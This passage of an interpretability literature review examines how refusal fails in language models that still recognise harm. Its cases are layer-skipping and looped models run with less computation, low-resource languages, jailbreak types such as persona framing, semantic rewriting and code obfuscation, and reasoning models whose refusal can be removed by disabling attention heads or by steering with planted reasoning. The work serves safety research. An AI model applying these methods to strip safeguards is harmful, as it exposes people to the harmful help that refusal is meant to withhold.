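Most of the loss came from skipping layers during prompt processing. WildJailbreak includes requests disguised as role-play, so HarmBench is the better guide to plain requests. HarmBench shows the same pattern with a smaller effect.

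When the model ran every layer for the prompt only, it also refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model refusing more prompts of any kind. Running every layer throughout brings both kinds of error close to the original model's level.

A linear probe at the last prompt token separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.946 at layer 16. FlexiDepth skips no layers up to that point, so skipping cannot have changed the state that the probe reads. The damage to refusal must therefore occur in later layers, which makes this the clearest of the three cases.

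Of the 200 harmful prompts, 62 received harmful answers despite a dangerous reading at layer 20. This result is harder to interpret because Li and Harris do not report how many of the 200 received harmful answers in total, or how many harmless prompts also had dangerous readings. The share of failures in which the model had recognised the harm is therefore unknown.

The researchers also restored one layer at a time, using WildJailbreak prompts to which FlexiDepth gave harmful answers half the time. Running layer 18 or layer 20 during prompt processing lowered that rate to 21.9 per cent. Layer 23 lowered it only to 46.9 per cent, and layer 32 had no effect. Nor did running layer 18 only during generation. Each test restored a single layer, so the differences depend on which layer ran and when, not on the amount of computation.

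A stricter test followed individual prompts and counted a change only when two automatic judges agreed. Skipping one later layer turned a refusal into harmful compliance in six combinations of prompt and layer, and left 170 other refusals intact. Restoring a skipped layer turned harmful compliance into a refusal in one combination. In that case, the user wanted an exposé based on unverified online claims. The probe reading at layer 16 strongly indicated harm, but the model refused only when it ran layer 20.

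A fall from 50 to 21.9 per cent implies that many prompts changed outcome, which is hard to reconcile with only one repaired case. The stricter counting may explain some of the difference, and some answers may have stopped being harmful without becoming refusals. There is therefore better evidence that layers 18 and 20 matter on average than that a single layer determines the outcome of any particular request.

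Li and Harris also patched a state between two requests for a tutorial, a harmless one on how developers can find and repair authentication flaws and a harmful one on how attackers can exploit them. They replaced the harmless request's layer-16 state at the last prompt token with the harmful request's. The model then began, "I am not capable of providing tutorials", but went on to outline how to repair the flaws. Patching in the run's own state changed nothing, and a random vector of the same length did not produce the refusal-like opening.

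This resembles Arditi and Obeso's experiment, in which Llama-2 refused to explain how to make a pie. In both cases, the model still treated the request as the original harmless task, but its reply used the language of refusal. But Li and Harris's result is a single example, and the model did help in the end. It also has no control in which a state from another harmless request is patched in.

The layer-skipping experiments cannot show whether the skipped layers turn recognition into refusal or improve recognition itself, particularly for disguised requests that still look fairly harmless at layer 16. Skipping a layer also changes the input to every later layer, so restoring that layer can bring back refusal even if another layer produces it.

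### Models that run fewer loops

A looped model passes its internal state through the same layers several times. With $f$ as the shared layers, $x$ as the input and $h_k$ as the state after $k$ loops,

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x)$$

Whoever runs the model can choose the number of loops, and fewer loops take less compute. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, measured how using fewer loops affects refusal. They mainly studied Ouro, a family of models with 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters that its developers trained with four loops. The "Thinking" versions had extra training in reasoning.

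Their main measure is the refusal gap:

$$D = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmful}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless})$$

A model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both score 0.

| Model | Loops | Maths accuracy | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 77.5% | 0.827 | 3.8% | 0.986 |
| | 2 | 69.2% | 0.644 | 20.5% | 0.987 |
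| | 1 | 30.8% | 0.133 | 62.2% | 0.967 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 80.0% | 0.834 | 3.5% | 0.989 |
| | 2 | 78.3% | 0.801 | 5.4% | 0.988 |
| | 1 | 51.7% | 0.463 | 34.4% | 0.982 |

The smaller model kept 89 per cent of its maths accuracy when run with half its loops, but it gave harmful help about five times as often. Harm remained almost as easy to decode after one loop as after four. The AUC after one loop was 0.960 in Ouro-1.4B, the version without the extra reasoning training.

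The refusal figures exclude answers that a filter classed as garbled. After one loop, the filter kept 38 per cent of the smaller model's answers to harmful prompts and 96 per cent of the larger model's, so the larger model's one-loop result is more reliable.

Azizi and colleagues also compared the probability of a sentence that begins to comply with the probability of a fixed refusal, without generating any text. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the complying sentence was more probable for 40.5 per cent of harmful prompts with four loops and 77 per cent with one loop. The figure for harmless prompts hardly changed. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no such effect, so the evidence for that model comes only from its written answers.

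The probe scores may partly reflect style, because more than a third of the study's harmful prompts came from AdvBench and none of the harmless ones did. Each loop in Ouro is a pass through the model's entire stack of layers, so "after one loop" does not mean at an early layer.

To find out what the later loops add, the researchers computed a refusal direction after each loop by subtracting the mean state on answered prompts from the mean state on refused ones. They then compared the direction after one loop with the direction at full depth.

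| Model | Probe AUC after one loop | AUC after one loop along the full-depth direction | Cosine of the two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.960 | 0.880 | 0.412 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.967 | 0.887 | 0.486 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.982 | 0.966 | 0.842 |

Azizi and colleagues conclude that information about harm is present after one loop, but not yet along the direction that produces refusal at full depth. The model whose direction had settled most after one loop also kept the most refusal, which supports their conclusion.

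The table supports a weaker version of that claim. An AUC of 0.88 is far above chance, which suggests that much of the harm information already lies along the full-depth direction after one loop. The low cosines may also arise because refusals at that point were only loosely related to harm: Ouro-1.4B-Thinking refused 31 per cent of harmful prompts and 17 per cent of harmless ones. A direction computed from those refusals would differ from the full-depth one even if the harm information had not moved.

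Removing the refusal direction at full depth lowered refusals of harmful requests from 95 to 13 per cent in Ouro-1.4B, but only from 98 to 75 per cent and from 95 to 89 per cent in the two Thinking models. Refusal depends heavily on this direction in Ouro-1.4B and much less in the other two.

Adding the direction after one loop raised Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's refusals from 32 to 91 per cent for harmful requests and from 49 to 69 per cent for harmless ones. The refusal gap in this test rose from −0.17 to 0.22. A random direction of the same length raised it to −0.05, almost a third of the way, so some of the improvement may come from disturbing the model's state in any direction. In the other two models, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose by similar amounts, so the models became little better at choosing what to refuse.

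Safety training usually scores the model's output after the last loop. When the researchers scored it after a randomly chosen loop instead, Ouro-1.4B's refusal gap with one loop averaged 0.43 over three training runs, compared with 0.07 for the usual method. Both methods nearly eliminated harmful compliance at one loop, but the usual method did so by making the model refuse about 90 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 55 per cent for the random-loop method. One loop can therefore support more selective refusal if the model is trained for it, though the resulting model was still far from usable.

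More loops do not always make a model safer. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, reports that safety kept improving beyond the four loops used in training, while scores on ordinary benchmarks fell. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that more loops improve safety on plain harmful requests but can reduce it under jailbreaks. In the 2.6-billion-parameter model, jailbreaks succeeded most often at three loops.

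Azizi and colleagues, by contrast, found that a role-play prompt worked somewhat better with fewer loops. They used fixed prompts, whereas the other study built its attacks against particular loop counts, which may explain the difference.

Running fewer loops removes all the later computation, including any that helps the model understand the request. The experiments show that the model needs more computation to refuse a request than to represent its harmfulness in a decodable form, but they don't isolate a step that connects the two.

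### Requests in other languages

Models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages that make up little of their training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 88 per cent of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most online text, but 44 per cent in the six with the least, such as Swahili and Khmer.

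A harm direction computed from the ten well-resourced languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other languages, mostly with AUCs above 0.85. However, harmful prompts in the least-resourced languages scored lower along this direction, and restoring refusal required adding more of it.

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan traced such failures through Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and the major Indian languages. They translated 100 matched pairs of prompts into English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

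The model's middle layers represent the request in a form that depends little on the language it is written in. A probe identified the language with 99.6 per cent accuracy at layer 1, 40 per cent at layer 11 and 96 per cent at layer 18, the last layer, where guessing would give 17 per cent at any layer. At layer 11, the harm directions for pairs of Indian languages had an average cosine of 0.95, and the average between English and the Indian languages was 0.90.

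Strengthening this shared signal in the earlier layers can make the model refuse, even though the change in later layers that accompanies refusal is nearly orthogonal to it. The researchers took harmful Indian-language requests that the model had answered and added the harm direction at one layer for every token the model generated.

| Layer steered | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
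| Answered requests that became refusals | 87% | 93% | 80% | 47% | 29% |

These figures are approximate. The main test at layer 10 gave 65 per cent (interval 50 to 78) and made the model refuse 4 per cent of harmless requests. A random direction of the same length produced refusals about 13 per cent of the time. The effect at layer 14 was therefore still above the random level, and the commitment layer is better described here as a region where the effect gradually declines than as a sharp boundary.

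Adding the harm direction during a single pass through the network raised the log-probability of refusal words by 1.70 at layer 10, as measured with the logit lens. The gain shrank to 0.62 by layer 14, and at the output the steered run favoured refusal words slightly less than the unsteered one. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model builds up a refusal over the course of generation rather than deriving it directly from the harm signal.

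The comparison doesn't fully establish this, because it changes two things at once. The single-pass test measured the probability of a refusal word, while the repeated test evaluated the whole reply. At the output, refusal words had a log-probability of about −38 with or without steering, or less than one chance in $10^{16}$, so they were not realistic next tokens at that position. This is perhaps because Sarvam-30B normally writes out its reasoning first. A fairer test would steer once, let the model finish its reply and then evaluate it.

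The researchers also used attribution methods to find the components behind the late change. In the last layer, the mixture-of-experts block, which replaces the usual MLP block, pushed towards refusal with an estimated effect of 9.5, while the attention block pushed against refusal with an estimated effect of −8.9.

Halving the output of the opposing attention block turned 54 per cent of the wrongly answered requests into refusals, but only 1 of 35 harmless requests. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 9 per cent. Reducing the output further worked less well and nearly doubled perplexity. Doubling the output of the block that favours refusal more than doubled perplexity and, in a test of only six prompts, produced damaged text.

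The opposing block acts in layer 18, well after steering with the harm direction has lost most of its effect. Many of these outcomes could therefore still be reversed at the last layer, even though a stronger harm signal could no longer reverse them reliably. Measuring a commitment layer with one direction does not rule out that a different change could alter the answer later.

It is also unclear whether the opposing block causes the language gap. The researchers identified the block from runs where the model refused, so it evidently opposes refusal even when the model ends up refusing. They did not show that it acts more strongly in Indian languages or in runs where the model complied.

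Another possible cause is the model's experts, the sub-networks among which it routes each token. Of the ten experts most associated with harm in English, five to seven were also in the top ten for each Indian language at layer 11, but at most two were at layer 18. Each language may therefore use different components in later layers to turn the shared harm signal into refusal, but this evidence is only correlational.

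Results from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model, partly confirm the account. The model complied with 28 per cent of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7 per cent of those in English. Attribution again showed a late block favouring refusal and an attention block opposing it, with effects of 10.2 and −10.2. Damping the opposing block left perplexity unchanged, but Kompella and Mahajan do not report how many refusals it restored. Strengthening the blocks that favour refusal raised the refusal rate by 24 points, to 59 per cent, but strengthening them further broke the model's output. This version of Qwen does not write out its reasoning, so Kompella and Mahajan could not use it to test the claim that refusal builds up during generation.

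### Whether recognition survives translation

Aziz and colleagues compared harmful requests with clearly harmless ones, which makes recognition look better than it is. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) repeats this kind of comparison and then uses prompts from XSTest, whose harmless questions resemble harmful ones. Balani and Panda trained probes on English prompts and tested them on translations. The table gives the AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B.

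| Language | Clearly harmless comparison | Harmful-sounding comparison |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model showed much the same pattern. Poor translation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Telugu and Vietnamese translations scored about equally well when translated back into English.

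A probe trained on English can also fail in another language because the model represents harm along a different direction there. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) avoided this problem by training a separate probe for each of 18 languages on matched pairs. The probes reached AUCs of at least 0.85 in Hindi and Swahili, even where the models often complied, but fell close to chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. In Swahili, then, the models may encode harm but only partly along the English direction. In Yoruba and Zulu, they may fail to recognise much of the harm.

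Kompella and Mahajan's claim that Sarvam-30B detects harm in Indian languages is plausible, because they used matched pairs and Hindi did fairly well in both of the other studies. But detection was weaker than in English. The harm directions for the Indian languages were only about 60 to 67 per cent as long as the English one, and probe accuracy was about seven percentage points lower. The steering results fit this difference. If strengthening the harm signal restores most refusals, the signal can still trigger refusal in those languages, but may normally be too weak to do so.

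### A shared cause and two differences

In all three settings, the models ran under conditions that their safety training mostly did not cover. Developers of layer-skipping models train the router mainly to preserve ordinary performance, safety training for looped models usually targets the last loop, and most safety training is in English. Zhou and colleagues' results on base models suggest that information about harm comes largely from pretraining, so it may carry over to new conditions more easily than its link to refusal does. Experiments that changed the training give this idea some support. Azizi and colleagues made one-loop refusal more selective by training on randomly chosen loops, and Li and Harris reduced harmful answers by training a router with feedback on the safety of complete answers.

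A control experiment in the looped-model study also fits this explanation. Azizi and colleagues deleted two of the 28 layers of an ordinary model, Qwen3-1.7B, without retraining it. The model kept 89 per cent of its refusal gap but only 63 per cent of its maths accuracy, the reverse of the pattern in FlexiDepth. Refusal is therefore not always the first ability to degrade when a model loses computation. It may degrade first in FlexiDepth because the training protected other abilities.

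The cases differ in how strong the harm signal is before refusal fails. In FlexiDepth, the signal is at full strength at layer 16, and the loss comes after that layer. In the language studies, the signal is often weaker from the start, so recognition and refusal may differ only in how strong a signal each needs. A probe can detect a weak signal because it is fitted to find the best dividing line in each dataset, while the model's threshold for refusing stays fixed after training.

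FlexiDepth and Sarvam-30B also differ in when they lose the refusal. FlexiDepth recovers most of its refusals if it runs every layer while processing the prompt. In Sarvam-30B, the successful repair strengthened the harm signal at every generated token, and a single-pass injection did not raise refusal words at the output. The two studies used different interventions, so their results don't directly contradict each other. FlexiDepth also answers immediately, while Sarvam-30B reasons in writing first, which gives it many more tokens over which a refusal can form or be lost.

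## Kinds of refusal failure, and when in the text they occur

Readings of a model's internal state can distinguish at least three kinds of failure that end in a harmful answer. In weak recognition, the state contains little information that marks the request as harmful. In unwritten refusal, that information is present before the answer begins, but later layers don't turn it into a preference for refusal words. In late recognition, the information appears only after the model has started writing the harmful answer.

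Telling these failures apart takes three readings:

| Failure | Harm signal at the end of the request | Refusal signal just before the answer | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak recognition | Low | Low | Low |
| Unwritten refusal | High | Low | Usually high |
| Late recognition | Low | Low | High |

"High" and "low" are relative to two reference groups: harmful requests that the model refuses and ordinary requests that it answers.

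The first reading should come from the last token of the instruction. In the models Zhao and colleagues studied, the harmful requests that the models accepted already resembled harmless ones by the last token of the full prompt. A reading there could therefore suggest that a model only weakly recognised the harm, when in fact it recognised the harm but didn't produce a refusal.

A low reading may also mean only that a probe trained on plain requests doesn't work on disguised ones. If a new probe trained on harmful and harmless requests in the same disguise also fails to tell them apart, weak recognition by the model becomes the more likely explanation.

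### Jailbreaks on a plane of harm and refusal

*HARC* found the harmfulness and refusal directions furthest apart in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. It also plots prompts on two axes at layer 27 of that model. One is the projection onto the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token, and the other is the projection onto the refusal direction at a template token just after it. Plain harmful requests score high on both axes, and ordinary requests score low on both.

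The researchers placed three kinds of successful jailbreak on this plane. Persona framings, which give the model a character to play, kept the harm signal but lowered the refusal signal. With semantic rewriting, which rephrases the request to sound acceptable, the refusal signal was present but the harm signal was negative, below that of ordinary requests. Code obfuscation, which presents the request as a programming task, lowered both signals and landed close to ordinary requests.

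Persona framing is therefore a good example of unwritten refusal, and code obfuscation looks like weak recognition, at least until the answer begins. Semantic rewriting fits none of the rows in the table. The rewritten prompts got harmful answers even though the refusal signal was present before the answer, which conflicts with the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. Either something outweighed the signal, or a projection at layer 27 poorly predicts what the model writes.

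Readings at other layers support some of these findings. In Llama, persona framings activated the harmfulness direction from layer 12 to layer 28, as plain harmful requests did. Activation for code obfuscation stayed near zero at every layer, so its low harm reading is not specific to layer 27.

Semantic rewriting gave negative harm readings at nearly every layer, with the strongest effect in the first few and last few layers. *HARC* suggests this is because the rewritten requests resemble educational or safety-minded text. That may be true in the late layers, but in the first few, the state at the last instruction token still depends heavily on the token itself, so some of the negative reading may come from how the rewritten prompts end.

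The pattern was less clear in Qwen2.5-7B. Persona framings and semantically rewritten requests both had moderate to high readings on both axes, with persona framings closer to plain harmful requests. The contrast between the two may therefore be specific to Llama. Only code obfuscation behaved the same way in both models, producing a weak response.

### Harm signals that return during the answer

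To see whether the harm signal returns during the answer, the researchers computed two more directions from the model's own text. They averaged the residual stream over the first 32 tokens of refusals, harmful answers and harmless answers, and took

$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{refusal}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}$$

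each scaled to length 1. In both models, the answers that followed persona framings and semantic rewriting scored high on both directions and clustered with the answers to plain harmful requests. Answers to code-obfuscated requests scored between those and harmless answers.

Semantic rewriting in Llama is therefore a case of late recognition. The harm reading was negative at the end of the request and strongly positive soon after the answer began. Code obfuscation shows a weaker version of the same change. *HARC* concludes that the model recognises what it is writing, but too late to redirect an answer the prompt has already started.

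The return of the harm signal is plausible, but the method probably exaggerates its size because each group's reading comes from the token where that group's signal peaks. The plot therefore shows that the signal is strong somewhere early in the answer, but not that it stays strong. Harm also unsurprisingly becomes easier to read once the model's own harmful text is part of its input, since the answer generally isn't disguised even if the request was.

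The return of the refusal signal is more doubtful. Along the response-side refusal direction, the average gap between harmful and harmless answers is

$$(\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}})^\top v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}} = \lVert \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}} \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two response-side directions. At layer 27 the cosine was 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Because both are positive, harmful answers must on average score higher than harmless ones on the refusal direction, whether or not any tendency to refuse has returned. In Qwen, the two directions overlap so much that the second reading adds little to the first.

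That the harm signal comes "too late" is also an inference from the models completing their answers. They would also complete them if the signal came early enough but nothing in the model connected it to refusal. *HARC*'s own training method ties refusal to the harm signal in the answer as well as in the prompt, so it relies on a model still being able to act on the signal while answering.

### Scores for perception and decision

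Weng and colleagues make a similar diagnosis with two numbers, both taken before the model writes anything. The perception score $P$ measures how strongly attention updates signal harm, and the decision score $D$ measures how much refusal evidence MLP blocks write:

$$P = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}_P|} \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}_P} \frac{s_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}_D|} \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}_D} W^M_\ell$$

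Here $s_\ell$ is the output of a harm probe on the attention update at layer $\ell$, before conversion to a probability. The mean $\mu_\ell$ and spread $\sigma_\ell$ come from the probe's training data and put the outputs from different layers on a common scale. $W^M_\ell$ is the refusal writing of the MLP block at layer $\ell$.

For each model, the researchers chose two sets of layers, $\mathcal{L}_P$ and $\mathcal{L}_D$, using 100 matched pairs. $\mathcal{L}_P$ is a run of layers where the probe does about as well as at its best layer. $\mathcal{L}_D$ is normally the earliest sustained run of MLP blocks after $\mathcal{L}_P$ that write more refusal evidence for harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, these were layers 11 to 13 and 14 to 18, numbered from 0. In Qwen3-14B, $\mathcal{L}_P$ was the last two layers and $\mathcal{L}_D$ was the last layer, so the same score can come from very different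 depths in different models.

Plain harmful requests that the models refused had high perception scores ($P$) and high decision scores ($D$), and ordinary requests had low values of both. Among jailbreaks, nested disguises, which wrap the request inside another task, had the highest success rate. They had the lowest perception scores in all three models plotted and fairly low decision scores. Semantic rewriting had higher perception scores but weak refusal writing. With adversarial suffixes, refusal writing stayed close to its level for plain harmful requests, and these attacks succeeded less often.

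The two studies agree about the reference groups and about the existence of jailbreaks that weaken both signals. They disagree about semantic rewriting, for which both tested the same attack method:

| Kind of prompt | Harm and refusal in *HARC*, Llama-3.1-8B | Perception and decision in Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High, high | High, high |
| Persona framing | High, low | Not among the groups |
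| Semantic rewriting | Negative, present | Fairly high, low |
| Code obfuscation | Low, low | Not among the groups |
| Nested disguise | Not among the groups | Lowest, fairly low |

The first classification treats semantic rewriting as a way of hiding the harm, whereas the second treats it as a case where the model still detects some of the harm but fails to write a refusal.

Layer choice alone cannot explain the conflict, because the harm reading in *HARC* was negative at nearly all of Llama's layers. Several other differences could explain it. One is that *HARC* used only successful jailbreaks, while the perception and decision scores are averages that include attempts the models refused, which would raise both scores. Including refused attempts may also explain why suffixes seem to leave refusal writing almost intact, even though Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix strongly suppressed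 the refusal direction in a small Qwen model.

The refusal measures also differ. One is a projection onto a direction and the other is a change in the scores for particular words, so a prompt could raise the first without raising the second.

The two studies also measure harm at different positions, *HARC* at the last instruction token and the other study at the last prompt token. A harm probe at the last prompt token may partly detect whether the model is about to refuse. Consistent with this, harmless XSTest questions that the models wrongly refused had higher perception scores than those they answered. Zhao and colleagues found that wrongly refused requests still looked harmless at the last instruction token.

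If so, a low perception score does not show that recognition is weak. The nested disguises might produce a clear harm signal at the last instruction token that fades within a few tokens, which would make them unwritten refusals. Measuring the signal at both positions on the same prompts would show whether this happens.

Both studies mostly plot group averages, so their results are more useful for diagnosing kinds of jailbreak than individual failures. A group whose average falls in the middle of the plane could contain prompts that all have moderate harm signals, or an even mix of prompts the model recognised as harmful and prompts it did not.

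### When refusal words appear in a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes at length between the end of the prompt and the start of its answer, so it can lose the refusal at the end of the prompt, during the reasoning, or in the step from reasoning to answer.

Weng and colleagues tracked harm and refusal through this text in six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They measured both at the start of the assistant's turn, at the start of the reasoning, at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, and at the start of the answer.

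Probes separated harmful from harmless requests at every position, but performed near chance with shuffled labels. Their AUC fell after the reasoning began and recovered at the start of the answer. One explanation the paper offers is that reasoning tokens also encode a lot about the task, which dilutes the harm signal without removing it. Within the reasoning, attention updates separated the requests better than MLP updates did, but the two were about equal at the boundaries.

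By contrast, total refusal writing by MLP blocks stayed low throughout the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.8 at answer onset. The median at answer onset was 13.9 with reasoning switched off, so the jump does not depend on the model reasoning first.

The researchers also tested four sets of refusal and compliance words on two of the models, and the timing held for all of them. With the main word lists, the highest of the three readings inside Qwen3-8B's reasoning was 1.7, compared with 18.7 at answer onset. Across both models and all the word lists, the difference between those two positions ranged from 10 to 26.

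These results show when the model starts to favour refusal words, but not when it becomes likely to refuse, because "Sorry" is seldom a sensible next word in the middle of an argument. A model could be set to refuse from the start and still show almost no preference for refusal words until its reasoning ended. The totals also compare harmful with harmless requests, so they show only the normal timing.

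### How early the outcome is predictable

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, instead compared requests by whether the model's final answer was a refusal. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on thousands of harmful and harmless prompts.

A probe on the final layer's state at the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the model would refuse or answer, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.95. The first token itself was a poor predictor, so the information lay in the internal state. The outcome was hard to predict across most of the prompt but much easier near its end. The separation between refused and answered runs shrank during the reasoning and grew again at the end, a U shape like the one in the harm probes of Weng and colleagues.

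Ri and colleagues then tested how much the rest of the reasoning could change. They cut each reasoning trace short at various points and sampled eight final answers from each shortened version. With $q$ as the share of those answers that were refusals, they measured

$$V = 4q(1-q)$$

which is 0 when every answer has the same outcome and 1 when half are refusals. After only a fifth of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2. For comparison, a trace that led to refusal 95 per cent of the time would score 0.19.

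Switches in the written reasoning between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance often made little difference to the outcome. At about 74 per cent of these switches, nearly all the sampled answers already had the same outcome before the switch. Compared with answering directly, reasoning changed a model's usual outcome for at most 30 per cent of prompts. It did not reduce both harmful compliance and over-refusal in any model.

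Even if an outcome can be predicted early, the prompt may not determine it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled five reasoning traces for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers for each trace. On a scale from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance, if one trace always leads to refusal and another always leads to compliance, the standard deviation is 0.5 across their answers but 0 within each trace. In all four models they tested, a substantial share of the prompts had noticeably less variation within traces than across them, so the outcome for those prompts depended on which reasoning the model happened to write.

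The researchers next took the 32 prompts per model for which the reasoning trace mattered most and resampled the text after each sentence. In a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its output), the first sentence often determined whether the model refused or complied. In one case, one opening led to refusal in all 15 runs, while another with nearly the same meaning led to compliance almost every time. The same openings had broadly similar effects in a Qwen model also distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually over the course of the reasoning.

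In both studies, the later part of the reasoning usually matters less than the beginning. They differ on how much of the outcome is determined before the model writes anything, and most of this difference probably comes from the choice of prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues included borderline requests and then selected those with the most varied outcomes. Ri and colleagues applied their probe to all kinds of prompts, and its errors could include a minority of cases in which the reasoning determines the outcome.

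### The drop at the end of reasoning

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, propose that refusal can fail at the very end of the model's reasoning. They trained a linear probe to predict refusal from last-layer states and applied it at every position up to that point.

In reasoning models with poor safety records, the refusal score rose, levelled off about as high as in better-aligned models, and then dropped sharply at the few template tokens that close the reasoning. The drop was larger in deeper layers. In well-aligned models, including Phi and Qwen3 reasoning models, the score dropped little or not at all, and sometimes rose. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop shrank and the models refused more often.

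The readings from these studies look contradictory until one sets out what each of them measures:

| Study | Reading | During the reasoning | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Separation of harmful from harmless requests | Falls, but stays above chance | Recovers |
| Weng and colleagues | Refusal writing by MLP blocks | Low | Jumps |
| Ri and colleagues | Separation of refused from answered requests | Falls | Recovers |
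| Yin and colleagues, poorly aligned models | Refusal score on harmful requests | High | Drops |
| Yin and colleagues, well-aligned models | Refusal score on harmful requests | High | Stays high or rises |

A high refusal score during the reasoning does not necessarily mean the model will refuse. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on refusals of AdvBench requests and ordinary replies to everyday ones, so harm and refusal varied together. The plateau may therefore show a harm signal that persists through the reasoning. The drop is also hard to interpret, because a last-layer score should fall just before the answer in any model that is about to comply, wherever the refusal was lost.

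Yamaguchi and colleagues' results support this reading. Their distilled Llama model is one of those in which Yin and colleagues studied the drop, yet its first sentence of reasoning determined the outcome for many of the selected prompts. For those prompts, the drop at the end would reveal an outcome that had long been likely. If the plateau reflects harm, both findings describe a refusal that the model never writes.

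Yin and colleagues also found causal evidence that the end of the reasoning matters. They fed each attention head's output at the drop into the probe and found a small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, that pushed strongly against refusal. Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 originally gave harmful answers to about 32 per cent of JailbreakBench requests, and disabling about 3 per cent of heads brought that rate below 10 per cent. These heads resemble the late attention block that opposes refusal in Sarvam-30B.

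The outcome could therefore still be reversed, though it was no longer likely to change on its own. But the measure counts harmful answers, so a garbled reply would also count as an improvement. Yin and colleagues warn that disabling many heads can make the output collapse, so they limited the number.

### Harm signals that compete with the reasoning

Written reasoning can also weaken refusal by supporting a different conclusion than the initial harm signal does. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models*, a 2026 ICML paper, examines this in GPT-OSS-120B. It identifies three separate directions in the residual stream: one for how harmful the request appears before any reasoning, one for whether the reasoning fits the prompt, and the usual one for refusal.

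Steering along the harm direction changed the model's behaviour smoothly, though strong steering damaged its abilities. The refusal direction separated prompts best but was the least useful for control, because steering along it made the model deliberate endlessly. Steering along the mismatch direction changed how much the written reasoning determined the answer. Steering one way made the model comply almost at once, while steering the other way made it keep doubting its own reasoning and go in circles.

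The paper then combined steering along the mismatch direction with harmless-looking reasoning that the model had not written. Together, these changes made the model comply with harmful requests that it had refused under either change alone. The paper concludes that refusal in such a model depends on an early harm signal, the written reasoning, and a mechanism that determines which of the two prevails.

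This suggests that a refusal can also go unwritten when harm remains decodable but the reasoning overrides it. That would not explain every such failure, because in *SEAM* one DeepSeek agent usually wrote down the danger before going ahead, so its reasoning and its harm information agreed. The GPT-OSS-120B failures came from artificial interventions, so they show that such overriding is possible but not how often it occurs.

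### Why a location needs a layer and a position

Locating any of these failures requires the position in the text as well as the layer. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, the harm reading for semantic rewriting is negative at the end of the request and strongly positive in the answer. In the poorly aligned reasoning models, the refusal score at the last layer stays high through most of the reasoning, then drops within a few tokens.

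Earlier layers always run before later ones only within a single token. The state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ depends on lower layers at position $t$ and at earlier positions. But once the model starts generating, the final layer's output at one position determines which token enters the first layer at the next. A late layer can therefore affect an early layer that is processing a later token. If the first sentence of reasoning settles the outcome, late layers produced each word of that sentence before early layers processed it.

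Studies of reasoning models should report position relative to a boundary, such as the start of the answer, because the length of the reasoning varies between runs. Several of these studies report it as a percentage of the reasoning, which makes runs comparable but can hide short events. Weng and colleagues took three readings inside the reasoning, and a signal lasting a few tokens could easily fall between them.

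Some failures involve a series of token positions. In *Question, Then Affirm*, a model refused a prompt that stated a proposition, but not one that posed the same proposition as a question and then affirmed it. The model's internal states at layer 52 differed between the two prompts. Adding back the missing difference over the last 21 positions of the prompt restored refusal in 12 of 13 selected cases. The steering that restored refusal in Sarvam-30B also spanned many positions, covering every generated token. A test at one layer and one token could have missed the cause in either model.

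## What safety training adds and what later training removes

Zhou and colleagues' tests of base models suggested that information about harm comes largely from pretraining. Developers add refusal later, in post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model and includes safety training. This difference in timing helps explain how a model can still recognise harmful requests when it no longer refuses them.

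### Eighteen models before and after post-training

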